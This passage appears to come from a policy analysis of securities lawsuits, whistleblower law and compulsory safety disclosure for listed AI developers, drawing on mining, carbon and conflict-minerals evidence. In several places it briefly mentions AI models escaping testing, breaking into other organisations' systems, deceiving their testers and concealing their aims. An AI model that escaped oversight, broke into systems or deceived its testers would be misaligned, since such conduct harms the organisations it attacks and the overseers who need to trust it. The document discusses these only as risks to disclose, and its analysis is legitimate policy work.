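| What matters | Prospectus suit under Section 11 | Suit under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the registered offering | Investors who bought while the statement was misleading the market |
| The statement | It was misleading about a material fact | The same |
| The company's state of mind | Investors need not prove intent | Investors must prove knowledge or recklessness |
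| Reliance | Investors usually need not prove it | Courts can presume it if the shares trade in an efficient market |
| Cause of the loss | The company can reduce damages by proving another cause | Investors must prove that the deception caused their loss |

The head of safety's knowledge could be decisive under Rule 10b-5, because investors must plead facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness before the case can proceed. In the Gap case, alleging that executives had received reports about the new range was not enough. Here the investors would need to identify the March report and connect it to the people responsible for the prospectus.

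In Slack v. Pirani (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under Section 11 only over shares they can trace to the misleading registration statement. The Second Circuit used that rule to dismiss a claim against Barclays in March 2026, according to Cornerstone Research. Tracing is easiest just after an offering. Once employees and early investors start selling unregistered shares, people who buy on the stock market may be unable to tell which kind they got.

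Investors also have to put a figure on their losses. Boeing's shareholders alleged that, before a panel blew off one of its planes in January 2024, the company had misled them about its commitment to safety. In July 2026 an appeals court reversed a decision that had let them sue as a class, because they had not explained how they would calculate the alleged deception's effect on the share price on any given day. An AI developer's investors would face the same problem, especially if its share price swung as widely as Anthropic's did in November.

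SpaceX's shareholders may not be able to bring class actions. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that the company's offering prohibited such suits and sent disputes to arbitration and a Texas business court. Lawyers expect a challenge to this arrangement, which no court has tested. If it survives, an investor who lost $500 would have little reason to pursue a claim over a misleading safety statement, though thousands of separate arbitrations could be expensive for SpaceX.

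### How hidden facts come out

The 1995 statute generally prevents investors from demanding a company's documents until a judge rules that their complaint is good enough to proceed. They must therefore gather evidence of what the company knew without access to its files, and much of that evidence comes from former employees.

The health insurer Bright Health, for example, warned in its 2021 prospectus that it might fail to manage its costs, but investors alleged that it already had a massive backlog of medical claims. In *Van v. Bright Health Grp., Inc* (2025), the Second Circuit revived their Section 11 suit, largely because of what three former employees told the investors' lawyers. One remembered a widely circulated email about a backlog of more than 180 days and a "war room" of executives that the company had set up to deal with it. The decision does not bind later courts, but it shows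 how much detail a single insider can provide.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements could stop employees from warning regulators. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed terms that stopped former staff from criticising it.

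An SEC rule bars anyone, including private companies, from impeding reports to the agency of possible securities violations. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. The SEC has apparently not announced any case against OpenAI over the complaint.

Whistleblowers who report to the SEC can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million, and federal law protects them from retaliation. Employees of listed companies are also protected if they report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, so Anthropic's staff gained a right in November that OpenAI's staff mostly lack. These laws are about deceiving investors, so they would not help an engineer who thought a model was dangerous but had no reason to think the company was lying about it. California's SB 53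 covers some of those cases. A Senate bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more, but Congress has apparently not passed it.

A lawsuit that isn't about misleading statements can also reveal what a company knew about its risks. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok, including its safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He had worried that Grok would help spread information about weapons of mass destruction, the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). He sued days before SpaceX's shares began trading. His claims are unproven and concern his dismissal, but if he has records of his warnings, SpaceX's shareholders could use them to argue that the company knew about a danger it had described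 as hypothetical.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

Critics of securities lawsuits argue that they encourage companies to say as little as possible, or to warn about everything. The legal doctrines partly support this view, since a company usually takes less legal risk by staying silent than by telling a half-truth, and less by using an adjective than by giving a number. The Second Circuit counted it in Gap's favour that its warnings were generic and had not changed since before the new range went on sale, because this made investors less likely to connect the warnings with the range.

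System cards are probably the most vulnerable to this pressure. They contain hundreds of specific statements about tests, which a shareholder's lawyer could compare with internal records. Now that Anthropic is listed, its lawyers have a reason to shorten its cards or replace results with general assurances. SB 53 limits these cuts by requiring risk summaries, but a summary can leave out most of what makes a 200-page card useful.

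The objection is much weaker against the rule on risks that have already happened. A developer can comply by changing "could escape" to "have escaped and could do so again", which gives investors more information and does the company no harm beyond some embarrassment. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed that models had escaped testing (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*), even though it exposed the company to stricter liability than any of its earlier documents.

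SpaceX's catch-all sentence about past and future misuse of its AI shows how a company can follow the rule without telling investors much. A court could still find such a sentence misleading if the company knew of one serious incident and hid it among trivial ones, but investors would first have to find out about that incident.

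## Whether compulsory disclosure informs investors or changes conduct

Shareholders sue after they have lost money. Supporters of a disclosure rule hope it would work earlier, either by giving investors information they need or by making companies behave better because other people are watching. One can happen without the other. Companies can write long disclosures from which investors learn nothing, and American mines became safer after a disclosure rule that revealed no new facts.

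### What companies write about AI

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 American annual reports for terms such as "machine learning", then read sentences from 50 companies by hand (*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025). The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) covers the S&P 500. Jaworski and Sutton used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to sort and grade passages from 9,821 British annual reports (*The AI Risk Observatory*, 2026).

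| | Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | The Conference Board | Jaworski and Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 7,000 listed in the US | The S&P 500 | 1,362 listed in the UK |
| Share mentioning AI as a risk | 4% for 2020, 43% for 2024 | 12% in 2023, 72% by August 2025 | 2.8% of reports in 2020, 41.2% in 2025 |
| How much is generic | Boilerplate "common", but not counted | Not reported | Of the 2025 reports that mention AI risk, 11% are boilerplate, 79% name a risk without details and 10% are specific |

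In 2024, 58% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks (Vien, 2025, *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*). By December 2025, the share had reached 83% (The Conference Board, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*).

These numbers give some support to defenders of existing law. Neither country had a rule requiring companies to discuss AI, yet a large share of companies did so within about two years of ChatGPT's release. But the warnings spread so fast that imitation probably explains some of them. In the American study, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some of those warnings are reasonable, since criminals can use AI against a bank that doesn't use it, but others may have been included because a competitor's report had one.

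The British study is the only one of the three that measures how much detail the warnings give. The lowest grade went to text such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A passage got the middle grade if it named an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining how the harm would happen or what the company was doing about it. It got the top grade if it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Only 4.3% of all 2025 reports got the top grade.

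That figure probably slightly understates how informative the reports are. Each report received the grade given to most of its AI risk passages, so one detailed paragraph among several vague ones did not raise its grade. The top grade also rewards companies for describing their controls, so a developer that wrote "our model deceived its testers and we do not know how to prevent this" could get a middling grade for an unusually informative sentence. Specific disclosure did grow from 0.3% of reports in 2020, though by far less in absolute terms than vague disclosure.

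To test the method, the researchers compared the model's labels with those of one human reader on 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages about AI risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risk were correctly labelled. All 40 test passages it flagged as past harm were wrongly flagged, so the researchers read every passage it had flagged as harm in the full collection. They found that only four of the 9,821 reports described an incident that AI had caused. Many of these companies may have had no incident worth reporting, but the low number suggests that annual reports are a poor place to look for accidents.

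Almost none of these companies build frontier models. The British sample includes 292 investment funds, and what a property fund writes about chatbots is weak evidence of what Anthropic would write about its own models. The most relevant evidence is the part of the American study that covers the ten largest listed technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They wrote more about AI than the other companies, but mostly about law and competition. When they discussed harm to society, they tended to blame misuse by other people. None of the 50 companies in the hand-read sample mentioned dangerous capabilities or the risks of many AI agents interacting. Those reports covered 2024, before the break-ins of 2026.

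### Whether investors use the details

The accounting researchers Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in 2016 that share prices reacted more strongly to an annual report when its risk factors were more specific, and that analysts were better at judging how risky the company was. They measured specificity by how often the risk factors used details such as names, places, dates and sums of money. By this measure, a developer that named the organisations its model broke into, with dates, would score higher than one that wrote only that models may behave unexpectedly.

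The result is a correlation. A company with a lot of news will write a more specific report, so its shares may be reacting to the news rather than to the report. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody reads risk factors.

Investors may be slow to notice what these reports disclose, though. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared American companies' reports with the same companies' earlier ones. Most companies reuse last year's text, so a change in wording is usually informative. Betting against the companies that changed their wording most and buying those that changed it least would have earned up to 1.88% a month, and changes to the risk factors predicted returns especially well. Yet prices barely moved on the day the reports came out.

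This gives investors a reason to compare Anthropic's first annual report with its prospectus line by line. It also suggests why the AI warnings of 2023 to 2025 were of limited use. When most large companies add a paragraph on the same subject within two years, investors learn little about any one of them.

### Measuring cheap talk by machine

Climate researchers have gone further than AI researchers in measuring empty language. Bingler et al. (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, trained a language model called ClimateBERT on climate texts and used it to analyze the reports of companies that publicly supported the TCFD's climate framework. The sample covered 818 companies from 2015 to 2020 (*Evaluating TCFD Reporting*, 2023). They concluded that the companies' support was mostly cheap talk and that the companies chose to report mainly information that did not matter financially. Companies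 disclosed little under two of the framework's four headings, "strategy" and "metrics and targets" (*Detecting Greenwashing*, 2025), the two where a company has to commit itself.

A larger study by the same team, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues' *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, covers 14,584 annual reports from companies in a world share index between 2010 and 2020. The model first picks out passages in which a company makes a climate commitment, then classifies each commitment as specific or non-specific. The cheap talk index is the share of commitments that are non-specific, so a company that made ten commitments and put figures on three would score 0.7.

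Bingler and colleagues wrote in a summary for investors that climate commitments rose by nearly 20% over the decade, while cheap talk rose by almost 80%. Companies that supported the TCFD scored slightly worse than others. Companies targeted for pressure by Climate Action 100+, a coalition of large investors, scored about four to six percentage points better. The coalition picks very large emitters, which also face scrutiny from others, so its pressure may not explain the whole difference. Companies with more cheap talk also increased their emissions more from 2017 onward, but the study found no clear relationship over the whole decade.

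These were voluntary commitments, so the study offers little direct evidence about compulsory ones. It nonetheless expresses doubt that making the TCFD framework mandatory would be enough without more standardisation and guidance.

Someone could build the same index for AI safety with fairly little work. The model would find each passage in which a developer makes a promise about safety, and separate vague promises, such as "we are committed to responsible development", from specific ones, such as a promise to withhold a model if outside testers get weapon-making instructions from it. Suppose a developer's prospectus contained 40 promises, 30 of them vague, and its system card contained 40, 10 of them vague. The prospectus would score 0.75 and the system card 0.25. Part of that gap would come from the type of document, so it would be fairer to compare two developers' prospectuses, or one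 company's annual reports from year to year. Sorting the passages by subject would also show cherry-picking, such as a developer writing at length about its safety committee and hardly at all about incidents.

The index could identify passages worth investigating. It could not establish selective framing, because that depends on what the company knew. It also could not detect lies. Kubient's invented figure for how much fraud its software prevented was highly specific and would have scored well. Companies might also learn to write for the index, and an AI developer would be unusually good at this. Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that companies already adjust their wording when they expect algorithms to read it.

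### Mines whose records were already public

The best evidence that disclosure changes conduct comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires listed mine operators to report serious violations, closure orders, proposed penalties and the number of deaths in their SEC filings (Crowell & Moring's *Dodd-Frank Financial Reform Act Imposes New SEC Reporting Requirements*, 2010). If a government inspector issues an "imminent danger order", the company must also file a Form 8-K.

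The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, already published the records on its website. This makes the rule unusually useful to researchers, because any effect must come from where the information appeared and who noticed it there.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Both groups had the same inspectors and appeared on the same website, but only the SEC filers had to repeat their mines' safety records to investors. After that rule took effect, safety citations at the filers' mines fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies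 made changes that cost money rather than just keeping better paperwork.

Investors reacted to the filings even though they could already look up the same facts. When a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger order, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website, and the typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse. The researchers call SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community". Financial firms accounted for about half the downloads of these 8-Ks and news organisations for about a quarter.

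The study's main weakness is the timing of the law. In April 2010, three months before Congress passed it, an explosion killed 29 people at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine owned by the listed company Massey Energy. Investors and reporters would probably have watched other listed mining companies more closely after that even without the law, so some of the effect the study found may be due to the explosion. The covered companies were also more likely to close dangerous mines, which is an improvement if the mine stays shut but a smaller one if the mining moves to a private owner.

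For AI, the finding weakens the argument that a safety-disclosure rule would be pointless because developers already publish system cards. Anthropic described its models' break-ins in its August Risk Report, and the same facts may have reached a different audience when they appeared in the prospectus. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the presumption in Basic v. Levinson that a share price already reflects important public information. If that were strictly true, repeating a citation in an 8-K should not have had any effect.

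### British carbon reporting

In October 2013 the UK began requiring companies listed on the London Stock Exchange's main market to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They had to give a total in tonnes, the ratio of that total to a measure of company size, such as sales, and their method of calculation. The total covered their own emissions and those from generating the electricity they bought.

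In *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The two groups' emissions had moved roughly in parallel before the rule, but afterwards the British companies cut theirs by about 15% relative to the others. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison and found a reduction of about 8%.

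The smaller figure, 8%, is probably more reliable. A study of company totals has to rely on weak data for the years before 2013, when researchers could see a British company's total emissions only if the company had volunteered them or a data firm had estimated them. Downar and colleagues used emissions that individual plants already had to report under the EU's carbon-trading scheme. Even 8% may be too high, because the UK also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in April 2013, and cleaner electricity would reduce a company's reported total without any effort by the company.

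A company can also improve its figures by moving pollution elsewhere. The rule did not cover suppliers, and *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* points out that even switching to energy-efficient equipment can raise a supplier's emissions if its production is dirty.

Jouvenot and Krueger also give evidence on why companies cut their emissions. Large investors reduced their holdings in the heaviest emitters, which also attracted more bad press. Emissions within each industry became more alike, as one would expect if managers looked at their rivals' figures and did not want to be the worst. When the first reports came out, companies with lower emissions than their peers gained value and those with higher emissions lost it. None of this happened in the rest of Europe. Tomar (2021) found a similar effect from an American rule that made factories publish their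 emissions from 2010. The factories cut emissions by 7.9%, apparently because they could now compare themselves with one another.

### Conflict minerals

The minerals rule that a court partly struck down also comes from the Dodd-Frank Act and seems to have achieved much less. Congress hoped companies would stop buying from mines that paid armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

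In October 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the SEC's conflict minerals disclosure rule had not reduced violence in eastern Congo and had probably had no effect in neighbouring countries. The SEC disputed some of the findings and methods, and the GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the result, according to Cooley PubCo (2024). Many of the reports companies file under the rule contain little information. Of the companies that looked closely into their supply chains in 2023, an estimated 62% said they could not determine where their minerals came from (GAO).

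Other researchers are more positive. One team compared mining regions with other parts of the same countries before and after the rule, and found more demand for minerals from certified smelters and less conflict in the mining regions. But the effect varied by mineral in eastern Congo, where conflict fell around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and rose around gold mines. Gold is easy to smuggle and hard to trace, so armed groups may have moved to it.

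Both results are uncertain because a war has many causes. Congo's government also banned small-scale mining in the east for about six months from September 2010, soon after the Act passed, and researchers have trouble separating the ban's effects from the Act's. The rule was clearly indirect. While a mine operator that wants fewer citations can fix its own ventilation, a phone maker had to question a supplier, which had to question a smelter, which had to know which mine the ore came from and who controlled the road to it.

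### Which AI safety facts resemble mine citations

Under both the mining and carbon rules, companies reported countable events or quantities, which outsiders could compare across companies. Investors, reporters or rival managers had a use for the figures, and companies could improve them by changing things they controlled. The conflict minerals rule lacked most of these features.

The effect of compulsory disclosure also depends on enforcement. Companies must report certain environmental fines in their SEC filings, and fines are easy to count. Yet Peters and Romi found in 2013 that companies had failed to report 72% of the fines in the study.

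The table applies these conditions to facts that a safety rule might require developers to report.

| Fact | Can someone count it? | Can outsiders compare developers? | Who might act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to other organisations' systems by a company's models | Yes, once someone detects them | Fairly well, after allowing for how heavily people use the models | Customers, insurers, regulators |
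| Breaches of the company's own safety framework that an auditor found | Yes | Only roughly, because some frameworks demand more | Regulators, reporters, large customers |
| Models released before planned safety tests were complete | Yes | Fairly well, if the company must list its tests in advance | Customers, rival developers, staff |
| Scores on tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Only if everyone runs the same test in the same way | Governments, security researchers |
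| How well the company can tell whether a model is hiding its aims | No agreed measure | No | Mostly other researchers |
| Chance of losing control of a future model | No | No | Nobody could check it |

Of the risks in the table, break-ins are the most like mine citations. They happen at a particular time, the victim may notice, and a bank deciding which model to let into its computers would want to know how many had occurred. The gravest dangers are at the bottom of the table because they have the least in common with mine citations. A disclosure rule based on the evidence would therefore cover ordinary failures better than the risk that worries people most.

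Experience in other industries suggests that reducing ordinary failures may not reduce the chance of a catastrophe. On the day in April 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people, executives from BP and the rig's owner were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. An AI developer could likewise reduce the failures it reports, such as break-ins, to zero while its models get better at concealing what they are doing.

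AI also has no equivalent of the federal inspectors who write citations against mining companies. A developer that finds its own incidents can therefore reduce the count by looking less carefully, which a mining company cannot do.

Dangerous work may also move to companies that a disclosure rule does not cover. Rauter (2020) studied laws in Europe and Canada that made oil, gas and mining companies publish what they paid foreign governments. The companies paid more for the right to drill, invested less and won fewer licences, and some of the investment shifted to competitors from countries without such a law. An SEC rule on AI safety would apply to Anthropic and SpaceX but not to OpenAI while it stays private.

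The independent auditor that Illinois requires will be the closest equivalent to a mine inspector, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The SEC or Congress could copy the mining rule almost exactly by requiring listed developers to repeat the published audit summaries in their annual reports and to report a serious breach on Form 8-K within days. These disclosures would reveal nothing new, and developers would have little reason to object to the cost. California's incident reports would be more informative, but they are confidential, so there is no public record for developers to repeat.

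Nobody could evaluate such a rule as well as Christensen and colleagues evaluated the one for mines. They had a large number of mines to study, many of them privately owned, and enough injuries each year to detect a 13% fall. There are only a few frontier developers, and their models change so much from year to year that a drop in break-ins might have little to do with the rule.
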